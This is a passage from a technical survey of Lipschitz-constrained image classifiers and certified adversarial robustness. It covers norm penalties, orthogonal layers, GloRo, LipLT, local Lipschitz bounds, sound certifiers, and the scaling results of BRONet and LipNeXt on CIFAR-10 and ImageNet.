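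Yoshida and Miyato tested a penalty strength of λ = 0.01 on four combinations of network and image set. Training accuracy exceeded 95% with and without the penalty, so a penalty this weak didn't stop the networks from fitting their data. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four cases. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100, for example, reached 69.7% with the penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did better than the penalty in two of the four. They studied generalisation and didn't test their networks against adversarial attacks, so these results don't establish that such a mild penalty makes a network robust.

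Using the norms to certify robustness takes extra care with convolutions. Yoshida and Miyato arrange the kernel as a matrix with one row per output channel and penalise its norm. But a convolution with a 3×3 kernel uses each input value in up to nine places, so it can stretch a change in the input by up to √9 = 3 times that norm. Ten such layers whose matrices all have norm 1 could have a combined gain of up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Cisse and colleagues arrange the kernel in the same way but divide the layer's output by the corresponding factor. Without that division, a valid bound must include the factor or use the norm of the convolution itself.

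### A band around 1

Instead of a soft pull towards 1, one can allow the singular values to vary freely within hard limits on both sides. Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, write the weight matrix as

W = U · S · Vᵀ,

where U and V are orthogonal and S is a diagonal matrix that contains the singular values. Each singular value comes from a free parameter p through the formula

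s = 1 + 2m · (sigmoid(p) − ½).

The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so s stays between 1 − m and 1 + m. Setting m = 0 gives an orthogonal matrix.

They studied the trainability of recurrent networks, not their robustness. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same matrix at every step, so any gain above or below 1 compounds over the sequence, both in the signal and in the gradient that trains the network.

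In one task, the network had to remember ten symbols for T steps and then reproduce them. For T between 200 and 1,000, wider bands made training converge faster than strict orthogonality did. At T = 10,000, the best band had m = 0.001, wider bands slowed training, and a network with no band failed to learn. The width matters so much because the gain, which can reach 1 + m per step, compounds. Over 10,000 steps, m = 0.001 allows a total gain of up to about 22,000, and m = 0.01 allows up to about 10⁴³.

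In a second task, the network had to add two numbers from a sequence of 1,000. Networks with a strictly orthogonal matrix or an unconstrained one did no better than a constant guess in 2,000 passes. The networks that learned had m = 1, 10 or 100. A band with m = 100 hardly limits the norm, so some of the benefit may come from how the formula changes training.

A band would still give an image classifier a known bound before training begins. With 18 layers and m = 0.08, the product bound is at most 1.08¹⁸ ≈ 4, the limit at which Chiron and colleagues' networks were most robust. Unlike the layers in their networks, these layers could have unequal singular values. It is unknown whether that freedom would improve accuracy or robustness, because recurrent networks have different difficulties from image classifiers. The method also takes more computation than a penalty, since each update of U and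 V means solving a system of linear equations as large as the matrix.

### Limiting the product instead of its factors

Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced GloRo in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their networks add one more class to the output, which stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class y, the score of the extra class is the largest value of

z_i + ε·K_i

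over all rival classes i. Here z_i is the rival's logit, ε is the required radius, and K_i is an upper bound on how fast the lead of y over i can change. The sum is therefore as close as the bound allows the rival to get within the radius.

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with K = 4 for both rivals, the extra class scores 3 + 0.3·4 = 4.2 at ε = 0.3. This is less than 5, so the network certifies its prediction. At ε = 0.6 the score is 5.4, which is more than 5, so the network abstains.

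Training includes the extra class in the cross-entropy. If the first class is correct, the loss at ε = 0.3 is 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the three ordinary logits alone. Training can lower this loss by widening the correct class's lead or by reducing K. Halving K with the logits unchanged reduces the loss to 0.34.

The layers can divide K in any way. Norms of 2 and 2 allow the same K as norms of 8 and ½, but a limit of 2 on each layer forbids the second pair. As with unequal fixed limits, this freedom adds no new functions in a plain stack, though it can affect training. In a residual network, the way K is divided can also change the function.

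The guarantee is as strong as with fixed limits. The norms are calculated accurately after training, and each image then needs only one pass through the network. However, the loss can shrink the whole bound too far, which is the weakness Losch and colleagues set out to correct.

### Tighter bounds on the whole network

Overestimating K makes the loss enforce a larger margin than the radius requires, so a tighter bound relaxes the constraint without weakening the guarantee. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a bound, LipLT, which is global like the product bound and fast enough to use during training.

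LipLT separates each activation into a straight part and a remainder. For ReLU,

relu(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

In a network with one hidden layer, the straight parts combine into a single matrix, ½·W₂·W₁. The remainder has slopes of ±½, so the whole network satisfies

L ≤ ½·‖W₂·W₁‖ + ½·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

The norm of a product of matrices is never larger than the product of their norms, so LipLT's bound is never worse than the product bound. It is lower whenever the two matrices partly cancel. In the network that computes |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), the product W₂·W₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, while the product of the norms is 2. LipLT gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

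With one ReLU layer, however, LipLT can reduce the bound by at most a factor of two, because the second term alone is half the product bound. In the earlier example, two layers with norms of 1,000 cancel each other, so L is only 1. With ReLU between them, LipLT reduces the bound only from 1,000,000 to about 500,000. In deeper networks, these reductions can accumulate across the layers.

Fazlyab and colleagues use the bound in a loss that rewards distance from the decision boundary. For a correctly classified image, the certified radius is the smallest value of

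(z_y − z_i) / K_i

over the rival classes. Suppose the correct class leads one rival by 2, with K = 4, and another by 4, with K = 10. The radii are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second rival sets the certificate although its logit is lower. A loss that looked only at the margin would work on the wrong rival.

Fazlyab and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation so that all the rival classes affect training. A setting t controls how sharp the approximation is. With n classes, it is never above the true minimum and at most log(n − 1)/t below it. For ten classes and t = 220, the error is at most about 0.01. The term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and gives the most weight to those with small radii.

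They report results that match or improve on the leading methods of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They also say LipLT takes about as long in practice as the product bound, because it runs in parallel on graphics cards. Other methods, such as LipSDP, are more accurate. LipSDP bounds L by solving a large optimisation problem over matrices that accounts for the limits on how much each activation's slope can vary, but it is too slow for training anything but small networks.

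### Bounds that hold only near one image

A bound on the slope near a given image is also enough for a certificate, and it can be much lower than a global bound. Near that image, many ReLU units either stay off and contribute nothing or stay on and pass their input through unchanged.

Yujia Huang and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. Their method finds the range of values that each hidden unit can take near the image, deletes the matrix rows and columns for units whose output is constant, and computes the norms of the reduced matrices. They also put an upper limit on each ReLU's output, so that a strongly active unit becomes constant too.

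The steep function

f(x) = relu(20x + 1) − relu(20x − 1) − 1

shows what such a method can gain. Its product bound is 40. Within 0.5 of the point −1, both ReLU units are off, so deleting them gives a local bound of 0. Within 0.5 of +1, both are on. Without the upper limit on the outputs, there is nothing to delete and the bound stays at 40, although the function is flat there. A method that combines the straight pieces before taking the norm finds that 20 − 20 = 0.

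Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, combine the accuracy of LipSDP with local information. Their algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Compute each unit's input at the centre of the region.
2. Bound how far that input can move within the region.
3. Find the steepest and shallowest slopes the activation can have over that range.
4. Solve a small matrix problem for this layer and pass a summary of the result to the next.

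The algorithm solves one small problem per layer, so its running time grows in proportion to depth. Narrower slope ranges give a tighter final bound.

### How far the product bound overstates the slope

The product bound can be almost meaningless for randomly generated networks. For one network with 30 layers of 60 units, Xu and Sivaranjani report a product bound of 50,682, while a slower global method, which uses no local information, proved that L is at most 0.577. The product bound was therefore at least 87,000 times too high.

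In a second example, a network with five layers of 128 units, the product bound on the global slope was 67. The most accurate local version gave 12.2 within a distance of 5 from the chosen input, 1.6 within 0.2, and 0.235 within 0.0016. The last figure equals the slope at the chosen input, so no valid bound could be lower. Neither network had been trained on a task, and training could considerably change the gap between the global and local bounds.

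The MNIST comparison is more relevant to robustness. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network with three hidden layers, penalizing its slope at the training images. For each of 20 images, they computed local bounds in regions of eight sizes and kept the largest certified radius. The average was 0.0122, 6.14 times the radius from the product bound.

The table shows this calculation for the first image, whose margin is 0.97. A local bound applies only inside its region, so the certified radius can't exceed the region's radius.

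| Region around the image | Bound on L | 0.97 / (√2 · L) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs (product bound) | 236.4 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.0313 | 47.5 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 0.0156 | 34.9 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 0.0078 | 14.3 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |

A smaller region gives a lower bound but also caps the certificate, so the best choice lies in between.

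Most of the 6.14-fold improvement comes from calculating the bound more accurately rather than from locality. For the region of radius 0.5, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, so it contained almost no information about any particular image, yet it was already 3.9 times lower than the product bound. Using smaller regions lowered the bound only by a further factor of about 1.6.

The improved certificates were still very small. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius, made the network fail on only 4.25% of the test images, including those it misclassified without an attack. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but the gap suggests that most images are much more robust than their certificates prove. A better calculation can reveal more of the robustness a network already has, but moving the decision boundary further from the images requires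 training.

Local certificates also take far more computation, because each image needs its own bound. The medium-accuracy version of Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithm, which they used on MNIST, took 3.7 seconds for a random network with five layers of 60 units. At that speed, 10,000 test images would take more than ten hours for a single region size. The fastest version took 0.04 seconds, or under seven minutes for 10,000 images, but its bounds are looser. For this reason, Fazlyab and colleagues prefer global bounds for training, and they doubt that local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over other ways of verifying a small region. Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithm so far covers only plain feedforward networks, not convolutional or residual ones.

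### When the calculated bound is too low

A certificate is more likely to be false when training determines the norms than when the network's construction fixes them, because norms determined by training have to be measured, and the certificate depends entirely on that measurement.

Power iteration underestimates the spectral norm if it stops early. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1 and a starting vector that weights both directions equally, successive estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997. If a program stops at the second estimate in each of ten such layers, the product of their estimated norms is about 20% too low and every certified radius is 25% too large. An error of this size does little harm in a penalty, so Yoshida and Miyato could use a single step per update.

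In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray (2025) showed that earlier certification programs for globally robust networks were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They identified approximations such as power iteration as one source of error. They wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code, and proved that it never certifies a prediction without a valid bound.

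A sound certifier must estimate each norm from above. One way is to start with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For the same matrix, the Frobenius norm is √5, or 2.236. The square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is 2.031, and the fourth root of the Frobenius norm of (WᵀW)² is 2.001. These estimates also converge quickly, but stopping early makes the certificate too small instead of too large. The proof still assumes that the network's outputs are exact, so rounding errors in them need a separate allowance.

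## Can a tightly constrained network win back its accuracy?

One can keep L = 1 and improve the layers, the loss, the size of the network and the training data instead of loosening the limit. Some of these changes help a network fit its training images, while others help it classify new ones. Nearly all the networks below also train with an offset or a temperature in the loss, so L = 1 restricts them less than it would with plain cross-entropy.

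### Layers that keep the whole slope

Under a cap of 1 on the spectral norm, the smaller singular values can fall below 1, and the resulting loss of slope builds up from layer to layer. The certificate still uses a gain of 1 in every direction, so this loss does not strengthen the robustness guarantee.

An orthogonal layer, whose singular values all equal 1, can rotate or reflect its input but never shrinks a change in that input. Some loss is unavoidable where the network gets narrower. For example, a layer that turns 512 values into 10 can have orthonormal rows, but it erases any change in the input that is perpendicular to all of them.

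One parametrisation that keeps a layer orthogonal throughout training uses the matrix exponential. Take any square matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The layer then uses

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(Aᵀ) = exp(−A), which is also its inverse. Therefore WᵀW = I for every θ.

In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and −a and a off the diagonal. Its square is −a²·I, so the even terms of the series add up to cos(a)·I, and the odd terms add up to a matrix with −sin(a) and sin(a) in the same off-diagonal positions. Together they give a rotation by angle a.

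A program can compute only finitely many terms of the exponential series. If it stops after A²/2, both singular values of the two-dimensional matrix are √(1 + a⁴/4) instead of 1. For a = 1 that is 1.118, and ten such layers could have a combined gain of 3.05, so a certificate that assumes L = 1 would be three times too large. SOC, which applies the exponential to convolutions, keeps more terms, but *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that SOC layers can still exceed the limit.

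They propose a formula without a series,

W = I − 2V·(VᵀV)⁻¹·Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every vector in the space that V's columns span and leaves vectors at right angles to that space unchanged. It can't produce every orthogonal matrix, but it takes less computation than most earlier constructions.

The choice of layer construction now makes little difference to accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same network design and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images. Clean accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. Their own layer did best, but a non-orthogonal layer with only a penalty on its norm was just 0.5 points behind on clean accuracy and 0.2 points behind on certified accuracy. Memory limits forced some versions to use fewer layers,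 so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

Non-orthogonal layers may do so well because training makes some of them nearly orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report this for three other designs, including CPL and SLL. Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, instead bound a residual block with several inner layers as a whole. They report accuracy gains of 3–13% over SLL, but on tabular data, not images.

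### Giving the margin to the right images

When L is fixed, the loss determines which images get large margins. One earlier loss subtracts γ·max(0, M) from the cross-entropy, where M is the margin. For every correctly classified image, this term lowers the loss by γ per unit of added margin, however large the margin already is, so training keeps trying to increase the margins of easy images.

Lai and colleagues designed their logit-annealing loss to stop this. With the temperature as a multiplier, it is

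loss = −(1/τ) · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its logit and multiplying all the logits by τ. They use τ = 1.33, ξ = 2 and β = 5 in most experiments. As p approaches 1, the factor (1 − p)^β makes the loss fade much faster.

Differentiating the formula for two classes gives the pull towards a larger margin:

(1 − p)^β · (1 − p − β·p·log p).

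| Margin | Pull with β = 0 | Pull with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

With the offset alone, an image on the decision boundary has about twice as much influence on training as one with a margin of 2. Annealing raises the ratio to about 19.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier loss and 0.284 with annealing. The radii also varied less with annealing than with the earlier loss, as one would expect if fewer images received margins they didn't need.

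An ablation on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how much each change contributed. The baseline is LiResNet, an earlier certified network, and each row adds one change to the row above.

| Network | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| + annealing loss | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
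| + norm-preserving pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| + new orthogonal layers | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |

The loss accounts for more than half of the gain in certified accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10 it did little for the larger of the two finished networks, called BRONet. Clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but certified accuracy at radius 0.42 fell by 0.5 points.

Lai and colleagues justify their loss with a theorem that is weaker than it looks. It shows that the training loss, measured by margins, is at least the test error minus a complexity term that shrinks as L does. This is the usual bound on the gap between training and test results, rearranged. A small L therefore keeps the two close, but the theorem implies a high training loss only if the test error is high, and it doesn't prove that the test error is high.

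### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower limit on the network's size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose there are n training inputs, each with d values and scaled to a length of about 1, and the network has p parameters.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

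- The labels contain some noise.
- The parameters have a moderate size, and a small change in them changes the output only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has almost the same value at nearly all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

If the network's squared error on the training points is clearly below the noise level, then, up to constants and logarithms,

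L ≥ √(n·d/p).

In the proof, the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches the noise at n points is at most about exp(−n·d/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about n·d/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

With about n parameters, roughly enough to fit the points at all, L has to be at least about √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about n·d parameters. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55 and n·d is 154 million. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways and their labels contain little noise. The law also gives only a minimum size, so training a network that large may still not produce a smooth fit.

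Béthune and colleagues' network memorised 50,000 random labels with L = 1 and only about 4 million parameters. This doesn't contradict the law, because a temperature of 256 let the network fit the labels with tiny margins. Scaling its outputs up to match labels of −1 and 1 would make it very steep.

### Fitting is not the main problem on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found evidence against their 2023 view that fitting the training data was the bigger challenge for 1-Lipschitz networks. They trained two such networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes, without the usual random crops and flips. The loss had an offset of √2, the margin that a certified radius of 1 requires.

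The fully connected network certified almost all the training images at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 0.14. Both networks did far worse on test images at every radius. The networks were therefore large enough for the 50,000 training images, although Prach and Lampert expect much larger data sets to need larger networks.

One 1-Lipschitz architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, depending on the loss used to train it. The architecture can therefore generalise well too, but nobody has trained it to be both highly accurate and highly robust on new images.

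A likely reason is that some of the most useful information in the images is very faint. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test images correctly. An attacker can change such faint patterns with a small perturbation, so a robust classifier can't rely on them.

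The strongest components have the opposite problem. The first 16 contain 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network using only these could certify 97% of the training images. But even an ordinary network trained on them classified only about 43% of the test images correctly. A network can therefore easily use strong patterns to memorise the training set robustly without learning much about new images.

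An artificial example shows how extreme the effect can be. Each input has 30 entries of ±1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. A 31st entry is tiny and has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier uses the last entry and is always right. An attacker can set that entry to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each of the 2³⁰ patterns separately. A million training examples cover less than 0.1% of the patterns, and the classifier can only guess the rest. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no method can learn it from a realistic amount of data.

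### More images

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at radius 0.14 by about 5 points. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of different sizes, with more passes over the smaller ones to keep the total computation equal. More computation on the same images helped much less. The gain per doubling can't continue indefinitely, and on MNIST it shrank as accuracy approached 100%.

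Researchers can't easily double CIFAR-10 with new photographs, so they add images generated by diffusion models. Lai and colleagues added 4 million, which made the training set about 80 times larger. BRONet's clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.2%, and its certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points for perturbations of size 0.14 and by 12 points for those of size 0.42. None of the layer or loss changes they tested improved accuracy nearly as much.

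By Prach and Lampert's estimate, one or two doublings of the training data would be enough to gain 7.7 points, but an 80-fold increase is more than six doublings. Generated images may be less useful for training than real ones, the gains from adding data may already be shrinking, or the network may be too small for so many images. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images raised BRONet's clean and certified accuracy by only about 3 points each, but they enlarged the training set to only about two and a half times its original size.

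### Larger networks

Certified networks used to be small, and Kai Hu and colleagues' LiResNet (2023) was an early attempt to scale them up. Hu and colleagues report that it had 51 million parameters and reached 45.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. Its 2024 successor had 83 million parameters and, with generated images, reached 49.0% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy.

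LipNeXt, published in January 2026, has up to 2 billion. It avoids most of the computation that orthogonal layers usually require by moving the matrices along the orthogonal set during training:

new W = W · exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Because Δ is small, three to five terms of the series are usually enough. In two dimensions, the largest step for which LipNeXt uses only three terms raises the singular values by about two parts in ten million. These errors add up, so after each pass through the data the program replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

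LipNeXt also has no convolutions. A convolution that averages neighbouring pixels turns an alternating pattern of +1 and −1 into zeros, so it can't preserve every change. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

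| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
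| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Enlarging a network helps most when there is enough training data. Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting on a small data set. With generated images, doubling the network's size improved every accuracy figure, although the gains at the larger radii were below one point.

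On ImageNet, LipNeXt improved with size even without generated images. The researchers trained separate networks for radii of 0.14 and 1.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
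| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the small radius, the largest LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 percentage points more images than BRONet trained with generated images, and BRONet is over twenty times smaller. LipNeXt has a much clearer advantage at a radius of 1, but there it is compared only with LiResNet.

In a separate experiment on 400 ImageNet classes, increasing the number of parameters 16-fold raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, an average of less than 2 points per doubling. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. Hu and colleagues don't report training accuracy, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement comes from a better fit to the training data.

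The certificates also depend on numerical precision. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt's bound on L therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only on the final certification step.

### The remaining gap

On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, nearly matching the 93.0% of the ordinary ResNet-18 in Chiron and colleagues' tests. LipNeXt needed 512 million parameters and training on generated images to reach that figure. The best ordinary networks, pretrained on much larger image collections, exceed 99%.

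Chiron and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 87.0% and an accuracy of 61.9% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. LipNeXt has a higher clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy is 55.8% at 0.42 and would be about 49% at 0.5 if it kept falling at the same rate as between 0.28 and 0.42. That is about 13 points below the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack, though LipNeXt's own accuracy under attack could be higher than its certified accuracy.

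This comparison favours LipNeXt, because the ResNet-18 is much smaller and was trained without generated images, which also help adversarial training. Brau and colleagues report that the most robust adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and reached 74% accuracy under attack. That figure applies to attacks that may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, so it can't be compared with certificates for the ℓ2 norm.

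The gap in clean accuracy is much wider on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, reaches about 76%. LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, scores 19 points lower when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 35 points lower when trained for a radius of 1.
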